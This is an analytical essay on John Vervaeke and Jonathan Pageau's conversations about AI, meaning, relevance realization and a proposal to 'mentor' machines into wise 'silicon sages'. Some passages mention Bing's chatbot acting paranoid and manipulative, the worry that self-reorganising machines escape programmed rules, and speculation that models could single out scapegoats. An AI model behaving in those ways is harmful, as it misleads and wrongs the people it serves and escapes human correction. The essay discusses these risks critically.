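# Jonathan Pageau and John Vervaeke's dialogues on AI and the meaning crisis

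## The speakers, their conversations and the terms they share

John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. Jonathan Pageau is an Orthodox Christian who carves icons and hosts The Symbolic World, a podcast and website about religious symbolism. Over several years they have recorded many conversations about attention, religion and the loss of shared meaning, and artificial intelligence gradually became one of their subjects. Their fullest exchange on AI is a March 2024 panel with the philosopher D.C. Schindler, which started from a video essay Vervaeke had released the year before. Vervaeke hopes that people can raise advanced machines to be wise, while Pageau interprets them through much older stories about idols and fallen angels. Most of their shared vocabulary comes from earlier talks that had little to do with computers.

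### Vervaeke and Pageau

Vervaeke has taught at the University of Toronto since 1994, in psychology, cognitive science and a programme on Buddhism and mental health. He reached his widest audience with "Awakening from the Meaning Crisis", a lecture series he put on YouTube in 2019. He had a fundamentalist Christian upbringing, which he discussed with Oldfield (2023) in *John Vervaeke on Fundamentalism Trauma, and Embodying Wisdom*, but he no longer speaks as a Christian. When Pageau once described him as a secular Buddhist, Vervaeke replied that he does Buddhist meditation, tai chi and other Daoist practices, and contemplation in the manner of the Neoplatonists, the late ancient philosophers who traced everything to a single source.

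Pageau teaches that people understand the world through symbols and stories, and that this way of seeing does more than decorate the physical facts. A blurb for his dialogue with the writer Mary Harrington, in Socrates in the City's *All Interviews*, summarizes the complaint that modern people have traded a symbolic vision of reality for a mechanistic one. The images he uses most are heaven and earth. Heaven supplies the pattern that turns some of the material and possibilities offered by earth into one thing with a name. For example, a crowd of sailors becomes a crew when a captain and a destination give all of them something to serve.

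A shared interest in zombies brought the two men together. Pageau says in *Cognitive Science and the Sacred* that after he talked about monsters and zombies with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, a commenter told him that a Toronto professor was talking about them too. The professor was Vervaeke, who had co-written *Zombies in Western Culture* (2017), in which the zombie stands for a people who have lost purpose, community and intelligible speech. Pageau asked Peterson, who was Vervaeke's colleague, for an introduction, but Vervaeke found Pageau's videos on his own and wrote to him.

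### The meaning crisis

The zombie book was about what Vervaeke calls the meaning crisis, a widespread loss of felt connection to oneself, other people and the world, and of the traditions that once taught wisdom. In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, Vervaeke writes that people in every age deceive themselves and fall into despair, and that past societies kept whole sets of practices to counter this. A shared picture of the world explained why the practices made sense, and a community kept them going. Someone who has lost both can still put together a private routine, but has no tradition to guide it and nobody reliable to correct it. When Vervaeke asks his students where they go for information, they hold up their phones. For knowledge they say science, with some hesitation. When he asks where they go for wisdom, he mostly gets an anxious silence.

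"Meaning" here is what psychologists call meaning in life, which leaves open whether the universe has a plan for anyone. In *John Vervaeke*, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Vervaeke what people are looking for, and he said connectedness, in particular to things whose value does not depend on one's own ego. In the research he draws on, a life has coherence if it makes sense, purpose if some overall goal orders the smaller ones, and significance if it connects to something important. Later studies added mattering, the feeling that one's actions make a difference. Vervaeke applies the scheme to video games, which have clear rules, an overarching goal and levels that show players they are improving. He thinks that if players prefer this to ordinary life, these features show what ordinary life fails to give them.

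Vervaeke's theory also has a historical half, which he summarized quickly in that early conversation with Pageau. After the collapse of the Bronze Age empires, thinkers in Greece, Israel and India began to picture two worlds: an everyday one full of illusion and violence, and a more real one that wisdom could reach. Augustine combined this with the biblical idea that history has a direction. From the later Middle Ages, the combination broke down. Theologians separated love from reason and put God's will first, Copernicus showed that plain experience misleads, and Galileo's physics left out purpose. Vervaeke argues that people still describe their lives in terms of progress, purpose and self-transcendence, although the picture of the world behind those words is gone.

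Vervaeke's historical claim is very broad, and the psychology does not really test it. Questionnaires can show what makes life meaningful for the people who fill them in, but not whether a thirteenth-century farmer's life had more meaning. The claim has to rest on Vervaeke's reading of philosophy and on present-day signs, such as the growing number of people with no religious affiliation.

Pageau accepts most of the diagnosis but describes it differently. Summarizing the conversation in *Cognitive Science and the Sacred*, Pageau (2023) calls the crisis the breakdown of the "binding web" that Christianity offered. He also compared the present to a carnival, the festival at the end of a traditional cycle when everything turns upside down before order returns. He therefore sees something to go back to. Vervaeke thinks a return to traditional religion is not viable for very many people, and much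 of his work looks for practices that could serve the same purpose. In his account, AI is a stage, "perhaps a worryingly late one", in a process that was already under way when T.S. Eliot asked what had become of the wisdom lost in knowledge.

### Relevance realization

In Vervaeke's theory, connectedness depends on relevance realization, the ability to pick out what matters in a situation from an unmanageable number of possibilities. He considers this ability central to general intelligence.

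Suppose a cook is frying chips, with the radio on and a child asking about homework, and the oil catches fire. The cook notices the flame, the curtain next to it and the child. There are endless other facts about the kitchen, such as the colour of the tiles, the number of spoons in the drawer and what the oil cost. Almost all of them never come to mind, because the cook has no time to examine and reject them one by one.

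The cook then has to choose what to do, and again the options are endless. Throwing water on burning oil is dangerous, even though the tap is close and water puts out other fires, because the water flashes into steam and sprays the oil around the room. So the cook must also notice unintended side effects. Vervaeke's own example is a person who strikes a match to see in a dark place full of gas. Checking every possible side effect would take as long as checking every fact. Finally the cook spots the saucepan lid and realizes that it can keep air out as well as steam in. Vervaeke would call that shift an insight, because something the cook had been ignoring turns out to matter and changes how the cook sees the problem.

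Vervaeke argues that rules, inferences and mental pictures cannot explain relevance realization because they all presuppose it. The rule "put water on fires" needs an exception for oil, the exception needs conditions, and someone has to judge whether the conditions hold. Vervaeke borrows this point from the philosopher Harold Brown and illustrates it with the rule to be kind, which means one thing with a child and another with a stranger. Logic does not determine which implications matter. "Today will be windy" has the same implications for everybody, but a sailor and a person staying in to watch films care about different ones. Even thinking of an object as a cup means selecting a few of its properties and ignoring the rest.

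Vervaeke looks for it in three kinds of knowing that he says underlie propositional knowing, the knowledge that something is the case: procedural (having a skill), perspectival (how a situation looks from where one stands) and participatory (fitting a role, as a teacher fits a classroom). The regress argument is strongest against hand-written rules. A large language model is trained to predict text and then tuned with feedback, so it learns from examples, and how far the argument applies to it is a separate question.

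This ability works by ignoring things, and sometimes it ignores the wrong ones. An advertisement might show attractive people laughing in a bar. Viewers know bars are seldom like that, but they buy the drink anyway because it has become salient, meaning that it grabs their attention. Vervaeke says the bias and the intelligence come from the same mechanism, so nobody can remove one and keep the other. He sees wisdom as the continual correction of that bias. On this view, a more intelligent agent, including a machine, is not automatically less foolish.

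Pageau recognised the idea at once. He said he had come to it by describing experience, without any science, and that Christian tradition speaks of a hierarchy of attention, with clear identities near the centre, ambiguous and monstrous things at the edge, and movement between them. Vervaeke agreed but wanted the hierarchy to be more dynamic, as in reading, where we build words out of letters and at the same time use the word to decide what a smudged letter is. Pageau saw this as the exchange between earth and heaven. The two descriptions match quite well, but the question of whether "heaven" refers to anything beyond the top-down half of the process came up as soon as they turned from single minds to groups.

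### Distributed cognition and angels

Distributed cognition is thinking done by groups, through language, institutions and tools, rather than by one person. Vervaeke's University of Toronto publication list includes work with Dan Chiappe on an example, the scientists who ran NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. In *Rationality and ritual Invited Cambridge talk*, he explains that Mars is too far away for anyone to steer the rovers by joystick, and that they sent back no video. The scientists still did excellent field geology, working as a team through the rovers.

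If a group can think, it may also be a kind of agent. Christian tradition calls agents above the human level angels, and Pageau associates one rank of them, principalities, with cities and nations. He and Vervaeke discussed the comparison between groups and angels in two conversations. *Collective Intelligence* (Pageau, 2023) followed a discussion with Peterson and Bishop Robert Barron and turned eventually to whether angels actually exist. *Angels in Scientific Terms* (Pageau, 2023) dealt with the agency, intelligence and consciousness of what they called interpersonal beings. They were trying to describe transpersonal agency, a pattern of purpose that runs through many people and that none of them controls.

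Vervaeke speaks of "hyper-agents" and is interested in how reality produces them, while Pageau holds that a city's people embody a principle that comes from above and ultimately from Christ. In More Christ's *The Fall Into Meta Consciousness*, Pageau argues that name, memory and attention hold a city together, so it remains the same city as its parts change. Vervaeke could accept nearly all of that. But in Pageau's *Can Angels Exist Outside of Humanity?*, a viewer recounts a harder exchange. As the viewer had heard it, Vervaeke asked Pageau at a conference in Thunder Bay whether such beings could exist without man. Pageau replied that all of the world exists through the Son of Man, which the viewer took as both a yes and a no.

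### The argument over "egregore"

In 2022 the discussion took up the word "egregore", which in occult writing means a being formed by, or acting through, a group's shared will or behaviour. Daniel Townhead and Kenneth Michael Florence, two contributors to Pageau's site, traced its history in a two-part article, *The Symbolic World vs Egregores*. The word goes back to the "Watchers", the fallen angels of the ancient Book of Enoch. Nineteenth-century occultists used it for a spirit their group had summoned as a servant, and later writers used it for something that emerges from a crowd by accident. By 2022 the commentator BJ Campbell was using it for whatever sets the fast-changing moral codes of social networks.

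Townhead and Florence reported that Pageau had "simply dismissed the concept" of the egregore. He objected to its reliance on emergence, arguing that if human beings are more than collections of cells, higher beings are more than collections of human beings. Townhead and Florence largely sided with him in their first article but challenged him in their second. If the New York Stock Exchange is the body of Mammon, the biblical name for wealth as a false god, then so is the London Stock Exchange, and they wondered why two arms of one being should compete. They also saw no sign that a stock exchange has conscious experience. They proposed keeping "egregore" for "headless" structures, in which several spiritual influences mix and none is in charge.

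Pageau took the idea to Vervaeke and to Jordan Hall, a writer on technology and society who had been using the word for the ancient gods. Their conversation, Pageau (2022), in *Egregores, Mobs and Demons*, came out as a podcast on 28 June 2022. In an excerpt, Hall, Vervaeke and Pageau, in *What Are Egregores?*, Pageau contrasts a ship's crew with the crowds in Tiananmen Square, which followed one leader for an hour and then turned to another. Vervaeke would not call such a crowd an agent. It organises itself, as a tornado does, but a tornado will wander onto ground that destroys it. Agency for him begins with autopoiesis, the continual self-making by which a living thing maintains the conditions of its own existence. A bureaucracy can pass that test, sometimes horribly. Pageau then brought up addiction, which keeps itself going while it ruins its host, and they agreed to call such processes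 parasitic. Hall's caution seems to me the most useful thing in the excerpt

: the members of a mob can all think, so an observer may credit the mob with thinking that only its members do.

Before that podcast appeared, Pageau recorded a conversation with his two critics, *Egregores, AI and the Golem* (Pageau, 2023). He thanked them for making him clarify his view and granted that "egregore", a term he had flatly dismissed, made sense for beings that lack a proper alignment towards God and therefore look headless or parasitic. Townhead suggested "golem" instead. In Jewish legend, a rabbi of Prague brings the golem to life to protect the city and then has to stop it. Pageau thought "golem" was probably the better word for Facebook and Twitter, because people had programmed them on purpose, and said it might suit AI better too. He had asked Hall and Vervaeke about AI without giving his own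 opinion, but here he said that the nature of its agency was unclear and that it might be only a projection of our collective will.

### From the video essay to the panel

The dates of these talks are easy to get wrong because many pages on Pageau's site are dated 7 November 2023. *Egregores, Mobs and Demons* (Pageau, 2023), the conversation with Hall, has that date, which is more than sixteen months after the podcast. Both conversations about angels have it too, although Townhead and Florence had already discussed the second in their articles.

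Vervaeke's video essay, "AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take", went up on YouTube in April 2023. Vervaeke (2023) released it as a podcast on 9 May, alongside a separate episode in which Ryan Barton, executive director of the Vervaeke Foundation, responded to it from a Christian perspective. Some accounts attach Shawn Coyne to the essay

, but the respondent in the podcast listing is Barton; Coyne is Vervaeke's co-author on a later book, *Mentoring the Machines*.

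Later that May, Vervaeke and Pageau shared a stage at the conference The Quest for a Spiritual Home in Chino, California. *How to See the End of the World* (Pageau, 2023), the recording of their conversation, came out on 2 June. Pageau's published timestamps list exile and Exodus, hope, Stoicism, the difference between an icon and an idol, and humility. They don't list AI, although it was much in the news and the essay had just come out. It may still have come up in passing.

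Pageau and Vervaeke's direct exchange on AI came in 2024, in a panel that Ken Lowry organised for his podcast, Climbing Mt. Sophia. Pageau posted it as *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Pageau, 2024) on 9 March, with a link to the Vervaeke essay that prompted it. He says on the panel that he and Vervaeke had been trying to hold the talk for nine months. Schindler spoke for philosophy, Vervaeke for science and Pageau for theology. *What Is Spirit?* (Pageau, 2025), a conversation between Pageau and Vervaeke posted in June 2025, again covers both AI and angels.

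## Vervaeke's argument: intelligence without care, and the proposal to mentor machines

Vervaeke argues that people have built something powerful without understanding it, and that it does not care whether what it produces is true. If they go on to build its successors, he wants them to raise those machines instead of writing rules for them. He made this case in *AI* (2023), with Ryan Barton and Eric Foster of his foundation, and restated it in scientific, philosophical and spiritual steps on the 2024 panel for Climbing Mount Sophia.

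### Borrowed relevance

The scientific step in Vervaeke's argument is that language models do not provide a theory of intelligence. He had hoped that cognitive science would produce a good one before engineers built a machine with general intelligence, and he greatly feared that they would "hack" their way there first. He compares the result to the atomic bomb, whose explosions people stood and watched because nobody yet understood the radiation.

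A chatbot asked what to do about burning oil will probably suggest a lid, and it won't mention how many spoons are in the drawer. People had already sorted what matters from what doesn't by writing many warnings about oil and water and almost nothing about the spoons. Vervaeke says models pick up human relevance realization in several such ways. Patterns in language reflect what speakers thought belonged together, and online content reflects what catches human attention. People then rate the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. A chimpanzee also notices what matters but has no text to learn from, so an account of how chatbots work would not explain how the chimpanzee does it.

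This point is about explanation and doesn't limit what a model can do with the judgments it has borrowed. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) built a system on design rules taken from Vervaeke's theory. A language model summarises each document in a large collection in light of a question, then summarises each one again using its notes on all the others. It designs a structure for the evidence, such as a table, and explores it with code.

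One test question asked whom Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. In Bram Stoker's novel, the ship's captain writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. On its second pass, the model identified the corpse as the captain. The system found all 13 victims, while none of nine rival systems did, and it beat the strongest rivals by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 8 on another. So a model can revise what it treats as relevant as it reads. But people still chose the question and the documents, and the system loses nothing if its answer is wrong.

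### Do models' scores predict one another?

Vervaeke also said on the panel that the models lack general intelligence "in a measurable sense". In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain the pattern. Vervaeke gave the example that Pageau's maths score would help predict his reading comprehension score. He said this was not true of the machines, which could reach the top tenth on what he called the Harvard law exam but could not write a good grade 11 philosophy essay.

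Researchers had already looked for such a factor by treating each model as a test-taker. Months before the panel, Ilić and Gignac (2023) reported a strong one in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also report one, using other models and tests. The last column below gives the share of the variation in scores that a single factor explains.

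| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

Ilić and Gignac report that the figure is typically 40 to 50% in human samples, so Vervaeke's general claim was wrong when he made it.

The higher percentages do not mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a full set of human intelligence tests. Newer models also beat older ones at nearly everything, which makes all the scores rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77% of the variation among his 19 models. He also saw signs that the factor weakens once models specialise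 in reasoning. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a decline.

Vervaeke's essay example could still have been accurate. The studies measure how well models' scores on one test predict their scores on another, while his example is about a single model being good at one task and bad at another. If three models scored 50, 70 and 90 on a law exam and 10, 20 and 30 on essays, each would be much worse at essays, but their law scores would still predict the order of their essay scores.

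That example is now out of date. The best models of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had left open and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a school essay no longer shows much about their limits. Vervaeke's co-author Coyne, an editor, gave a similar example on the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, Into the Impossible. Coyne's son had asked ChatGPT for a story about a boy made of concrete, and Coyne found the result pedestrian. He thought machines would tell compelling stories only once they could care. Vervaeke's argument doesn't need this claim, which could turn out to be false, because a model might learn to write a good story without caring about anything.

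By May 2025 Vervaeke had partly retreated from his denial that language models were general. *What AI Can Never Be* (Vervaeke, 2025) grants them "forms of generalized intelligence" but argues that they lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing. His earlier denial and his remark about the essay depended on what models could not do at the time. His complaint that nobody has explained intelligence by building them does not depend on those limits, and neither does his argument about caring, which would apply equally to a machine that passed every exam.

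### Intelligence and rationality

In the philosophical step of his argument, Vervaeke separates intelligence from rationality, which he defines as the way people deal with the self-deception that using their intelligence inevitably produces. For example, a clever investor whose shares are falling can think of ten reasons why they will recover. She needs rationality to notice that she wanted to keep the shares before she thought of any reasons. Vervaeke told the panel that intelligence explains "maybe 30%" of the variance in rationality, and less of the variance in wisdom. If so, the correlation between intelligence and rationality is about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3), so intelligent people are more rational on average, with plenty of exceptions.

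To correct herself, the investor must be able to examine her own thinking and want to do so. Vervaeke says this requires caring about the truth and not wanting self-deception to undermine her sense of agency. In his view, language models make things up and do not care that they do. He concludes that their makers are producing highly intelligent and highly irrational machines.

He also thinks people are rational together. In notes on the first half hour of the essay, the blog New Savanna quotes his view that reason holds a person together and joins people to one another "so we can be bound to the world".

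It is harder to say what caring adds to correction. The system that identified the dead captain revised its earlier reading because its designers had told it to recheck. Vervaeke wants an agent that would recheck without being told, because being wrong bothers it. The two may perform equally well on a fixed task, but the difference would matter most where nobody had thought to ask for a check.

### Why theology comes in

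The spiritual step follows from the other two. Vervaeke told the panel that people were releasing "a pantomime of genuine intelligence" into the world while knowing very little about it. He expects people to ask what is left as machines take over more of what once seemed distinctively human. He thinks some will give in and become cyborgs, while others will hold on to what they cannot put into words about having a body and about their relation to something mysterious and ultimate. He therefore predicts that theology will become central again. According to its published description, the essay closes with a warning about a *kairos*, Greek for a decisive moment.

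Vervaeke thinks machines will not share these things because nobody can state them in propositions and so put them into a machine. This does not seem to follow, since a neural network learns to recognise a face from examples, without engineers giving it propositions about how to do so. Vervaeke himself told the panel that "we don't even program these machines anymore". If machines cannot share some part of human life, the reason must be that they lack a body or a stake in the world.

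### Why caring needs autopoiesis

Vervaeke thinks that nothing can care about information unless it cares about itself. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees but is no worse off if the room freezes. A bacterium has to keep itself alive, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. Vervaeke therefore treats this self-maintenance, or autopoiesis, as the source of all caring, including caring about truth, and he told the panel, "I don't think there's artificial intelligence without artificial life."

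On this account, a language model falls somewhere between a table and a bacterium. A carpenter assembles a table piece by piece, whereas a model organises itself as it trains. But unlike a bacterium, a model does nothing to secure the conditions of its own existence, and everything it does is for its users.

This is also how he distinguishes simulating intelligence from instantiating it. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI is like a cash machine, which does a bank teller's job without anyone claiming that it shows how the teller thinks. Strong AI would be a real case of intelligence. Vervaeke does not think that being artificial rules this out, since an aeroplane is artificial and really flies, as it did when it took him to Dallas. Building aeroplanes also taught engineers that lift and propulsion can come from separate mechanisms,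 although birds and insects use the same one for both. By the same standard, an intelligent machine would have to really solve problems for itself.

Even if caring begins with self-maintenance, it need not lead to a love of truth. A bacterium maintains itself with no interest in truth, and people often deceive themselves in ways that help them get by. Autopoiesis would at most give a machine something to care about, and Vervaeke relies on the machine's upbringing to teach it to love truth.

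### Is relevance realization computable?

A few months after the panel, Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues published the fullest written version of this argument, *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They say an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already fixed the possible states, the allowed moves and the goal, as in chess. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody has done this.

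An engineer writing a procedure to find whatever is relevant in any situation cannot list the candidates in advance, because there are endless ways to divide a situation into features. Nor can she search for a property that all relevant things share, because there isn't one. A second procedure to narrow the search would need its own limits, which leads to the same regress as the rule about fires. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization cannot itself be an algorithm. In their account, organisms can do it because they already have the goal of staying alive. Jaeger and colleagues also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computation can completely capture a system whose working parts all produce one another. They concede that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, and claim only that no algorithm can capture all of it.

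One reply is that they define computation too narrowly. An artificial-life researcher, in a review also headed *Naturalizing relevance realization*, proposes that many automata exchanging information could avoid the regress, and that life computes things that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. But Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that every general model of computation known so far has the same power. This reply therefore requires a kind of computer that nobody has.

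Simulations do not settle the matter either. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* reports a working computer version of Rosen's model organism that reached a steady state in some runs and became inactive in others. Defenders of Rosen's view can accept this. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) grant that people can simulate some aspects of living things. They deny only that an algorithm fully describes how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence. *Closing the Loop* (2024) adds that critics often misunderstand Rosen, who never used the word "computable" in his best-known book.

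The bacterium is a bigger problem for the argument. Jaeger and colleagues say that it can tell food from poison because countless generations of its ancestors went through trial and error. That history narrowed down its world before it was born. Training does something similar for a neural network, and nobody has to write a rule for relevance in either case. Jaeger and colleagues answer that programmers still give the network its frame, if only implicitly, and that its goals come from outside. That may be true, but this reply is about whose goals they are and depends little on the regress. Mathematics alone cannot show that minds exceed machines either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, who are open to the idea that cognition is not algorithmic, note that researchers have proved undecidability only in mathematical models of physical systems and never in nature.

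Whether a machine could have goals of its own is then a question for artificial life research. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, presents the case that software could maintain itself in the relevant sense, because the relations between its parts may matter more than their chemistry. She says the argument "still rages", and that nobody has yet produced virtual life that combines the self-making, agency and open-ended adaptation she requires.

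### The thresholds

Vervaeke presents the future of AI as a series of thresholds, points at which people must choose whether to give machines a further capacity. He chose the word "threshold" because he disliked the graphs that circulated in 2023, which showed a single variable rising to either utopia or extinction.

Vervaeke first asks whether developers should make machines that truly correct themselves. They might decline because of the cost. He told the panel that a language model takes as much energy as running Toronto for two weeks, though he gave no source. If developers decline, they would keep releasing ever stronger imitations of intelligence that do not care about anything. Such machines could kill people out of indifference. Vervaeke also expects them to make mistakes that cost their owners millions, which would give companies a reason to reconsider.

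If developers want self-correction, Vervaeke thinks they will have to give machines some awareness of their own thinking and something to care about, and therefore bodies with real needs. On Into the Impossible he stressed that this step is not inevitable, since it would take a huge commitment to mining rare metals and moving materials. According to the New Savanna notes, he and his guests worried that the pornography industry and the military would drive it. Bodies would also make alignment harder by "orders of magnitude", he told the panel, and would raise ethical as well as economic problems, because people could wrong a machine with real needs.

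Vervaeke also argues that there must be more than one self-correcting machine. He bases this on a trade-off in statistics, in which a learner with rigid assumptions misses real patterns and a very flexible one mistakes noise for patterns. Presumably he means that learners with different weaknesses can catch one another's errors. He also takes from the philosopher Hegel the idea that norms arise when agents recognise each other as agents, so the machines would have to form a culture.

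Engineers have so far found an easier way that does not require a body. Since late 2024 they have built models that reason at length before they answer, and Theologitis and colleagues got better answers from a system that rereads its documents, organises the evidence and explores it with code. Vervaeke can reply that this is not *genuine* self-correction, but companies that want fewer expensive mistakes may be satisfied with it and so have little reason to cross his later thresholds.

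### Mentoring

Almost as soon as the essay came out, Coyne offered to make it easier for general readers to follow. *Mentoring the Machines*, which they planned in four parts, follows the essay's structure. Coyne writes most of the narrative, and Vervaeke handles the argument and the science. The title comes from Vervaeke's comparison of people to parents and machines to children.

Vervaeke sees only two ways to align a machine that can transform itself, which are to program rules into it or to mentor it. He expects rules to fail because a machine that reorganises itself may escape them. Parents mentor children through example, conversation and a shared culture, and hope that they come to care about doing right. He told Keating that there is no guarantee. In the essay he asked a question that parents also face: "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?"

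A child who has food, safety and people to talk to will become intelligent without much further help, so engineers have always had plenty of intelligence to copy. Rationality and wisdom are much rarer. Vervaeke concludes that to mentor machines, people would have to become wiser themselves and put more wisdom into the online writing that machines learn from.

Companies shape their models mostly through examples and feedback, which the choice between programming and mentoring leaves out. This process looks more like raising a child than writing rules, but on Vervaeke's account, current models have no one in them to raise. His proposal therefore applies mainly to machines that do not exist yet.

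Vervaeke wants the mentors to teach machines to care as much as possible about what is true, good and beautiful, rather than to serve human wishes. On the panel, he described this as aligning them "to God", and asked to be allowed to speak non-theistically. He hopes the machines would become humble on discovering that reality is far too complex for them to master, however powerful they become. He calls such machines silicon sages.

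Vervaeke sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same, with a better understanding of enlightenment than any human teacher has had. They might fail, which would give people good evidence that human beings are special in some way and a clearer idea of what to cultivate. Or they might become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He considers this the least likely, because the enlightened people we know of extended their compassion to other people and other living things.

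## Pageau's warnings, and how much of them Vervaeke accepts

After Vervaeke summarised his essay during the Climbing Mount Sophia panel, Pageau did not dispute the cognitive science. He was more worried about the people who build and use the machines, and about what the machines might pick up from them. Vervaeke accepted most of this, and several times he gave Pageau's argument more support than Pageau had.

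### Mammon

Pageau said that something like Mammon may be driving AI. AI takes huge amounts of capital, and companies rush to adopt it because they are afraid of coming last. People who build AI unknowingly strengthen the greed and rivalry that make them build it. He called this combination of greed and rivalry an agency because, like an arms race, it pushes everyone in one direction and no individual can control it.

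Pageau cited social media as an earlier case. Facebook earns money by showing advertisements, so it needs people to stay on the platform, and rage keeps them there. He said even the people at Facebook did not realise what they were subjecting their users to. He also mentioned that Elon Musk told Jordan Peterson that OpenAI and ChatGPT were about the most dangerous thing in the world, then built his own chatbot, Grok. Someone in Musk's position can argue that a dangerous machine is safer in his hands than in a rival's, but his rivals can make the same argument.

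Vervaeke agreed that people should think about AI in terms of agency, and said those who call it just another tool have misunderstood it. He spoke of Molochian forces, after Moloch, the god to whom people in the Hebrew Bible sacrifice their children. He also thought Pageau's point was stronger because developers build models out of distributed cognition. Facebook's software only selected which posts people saw, but a language model learns from what people have written, so their greed and rage can affect its replies as well as a company's reasons for building it.

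Competition can explain the AI race without a god. If each company gains by moving faster whatever its rivals do, all of them will hurry, even those that would prefer to slow down. But the race does resemble the self-maintaining processes that Vervaeke is willing to call agents, since profits pay for the next round of machines and a company that drops out loses its influence. Talking about Mammon also draws attention to a problem that obedient machines would not solve, because a company could still use them to keep people scrolling.

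### The speaking image

Pageau also warned about idolatry. He thinks people tend to put the things they make above themselves without noticing who gains power when they do. About six months before the panel, the Quebec government sent a survey to students, including his daughter, but not to their parents. It asked whether the students would be willing to tell their problems to an AI counsellor. As Pageau described it, the appeal was that a machine has no human prejudice.

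Pageau connected this with Revelation, the last book of the Bible, in which people worship a beast after another figure gives an image of it a voice. A student who confides in an AI counsellor may likewise think she is talking to something above human quarrels, although the company that owns it decides how it answers. Pageau expects the real power to go to the few people rich enough to control such systems.

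A survey does not show that the government put AI above anyone, and a shy student might have sensible reasons for preferring a machine. The warning is more convincing about the promise of neutrality, because models can pick up human prejudices in training, and a student would find these harder to challenge if she believed the machine could not be prejudiced.

In *AI: The Beast or Jerusalem?*, a 2022 episode of Peterson's podcast, the chip designer Jim Keller had already given Pageau a reason to worry less about concentrated power. Keller said that computing quickly becomes cheap and that AI research is remarkably open, so many people could have models of their own. This has partly happened, as anyone can now download a capable model. But having access to other models would not help the student much, because the government would choose her counsellor.

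Vervaeke said he took the warning about idols very seriously. Cults were already forming around AI, as he had predicted in the essay. He agreed that people should not try to make gods, which is why he proposes silicon sages instead. Later Vervaeke, who is looking for alternatives to traditional religion, conceded that secularism had wiped out people's education in how to relate to beings greater than themselves.

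### Divination and scapegoats

The discussion of divination began when Schindler asked whether a machine could read symbols. Pageau had tried this with ChatGPT and found it quite good at spotting analogies, since language already contains so many. If he asked about two images, it might suggest a connection he had not thought of. He said the result would be gibberish to a person without insight, because the insight was not in the model. He compared this to gematria, a Jewish way of reading scripture in which letters stand for numbers and readers look for links between words whose letters add up to the same total.

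Pageau then compared language models to divination, though he admitted he did not understand how ancient divination worked. He thinks that some motives run through whole societies without anyone fully understanding them, and that the connections between words preserve them. Ancient people tossed objects and interpreted the results, and he sees this as a mechanical way of reaching those motives. Training a model looks to him like a far more powerful version of the same thing, so developers may "catch something without knowing what we're catching". For listeners who disliked talk of gods, he suggested thinking of patterns that have run through human societies for 100,000 years.

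Pageau thought people had already seen this happen with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which began to act paranoid and behave like a "psycho" former partner soon after its release in 2023. That pattern was easy to recognise, but he was more afraid of patterns that people would not recognise until it was too late.

Pageau's main example is scapegoating. Schindler mentioned René Girard, the French theorist who argued that a divided community can make peace by uniting against a victim. Suppose an office loses a big client, and after a tense week everybody agrees that the new accountant was careless. They feel like a team again, and none of them would say they had sacrificed her. Pageau thinks that groups often form their identity this way, that human sacrifice follows the same pattern, and that language still carries that pattern. If the office manager asked an AI model whom to dismiss, it might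 also choose the accountant and give plausible reasons.

Vervaeke again began by strengthening the argument. He said that people do not know how they have stored so much of their sense of relevance in language, so developers cannot know everything they have copied. But he pointed out that the ancient Greeks distinguished sorcery, which they criticised on moral and intellectual grounds, from divination, which they took seriously and cultivated with care. He takes this as proof that a society can learn to deal well with powers it only partly understands.

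Schindler suggested that a sorcerer tries to use higher powers for human ends and becomes their tool, whereas divination means listening and being willing to change. On this account, most chatbot use looks more like sorcery, since people type in what they want and companies train the models to provide it.

Vervaeke's other reply was that the same inheritance also contains remedies, or "maybe angels". The Buddha and Plato undermined what he called the grammar of sacrifice, and Jesus did so profoundly. He wanted developers to put more of this into the training data, but admitted that they were not doing so. He also imagined that machines might begin sacrificing themselves, which would give companies a financial reason to find out why. Pageau replied that the machines would sacrifice us instead, which is closer to how scapegoating usually works. Plato and the gospels are surely in the training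 data already, so the harder problem is getting a model to draw on them when it matters.

### Is training like divination?

Pageau described training as people sorting random output into good and bad over many rounds. Keller had given him a better description in 2022. A new model does produce garbage, but developers correct it with real text. The model predicts the next word, a program measures the error and adjusts the calculations that led to it, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. People rate the model's output later, when it can already write fluently. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the output instead.

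Pageau's version fits AlphaGo better. Keller explained that this Go-playing program improved partly by playing games that began with random moves and learning from whichever moves won. Even there, the rules of Go determined which moves won.

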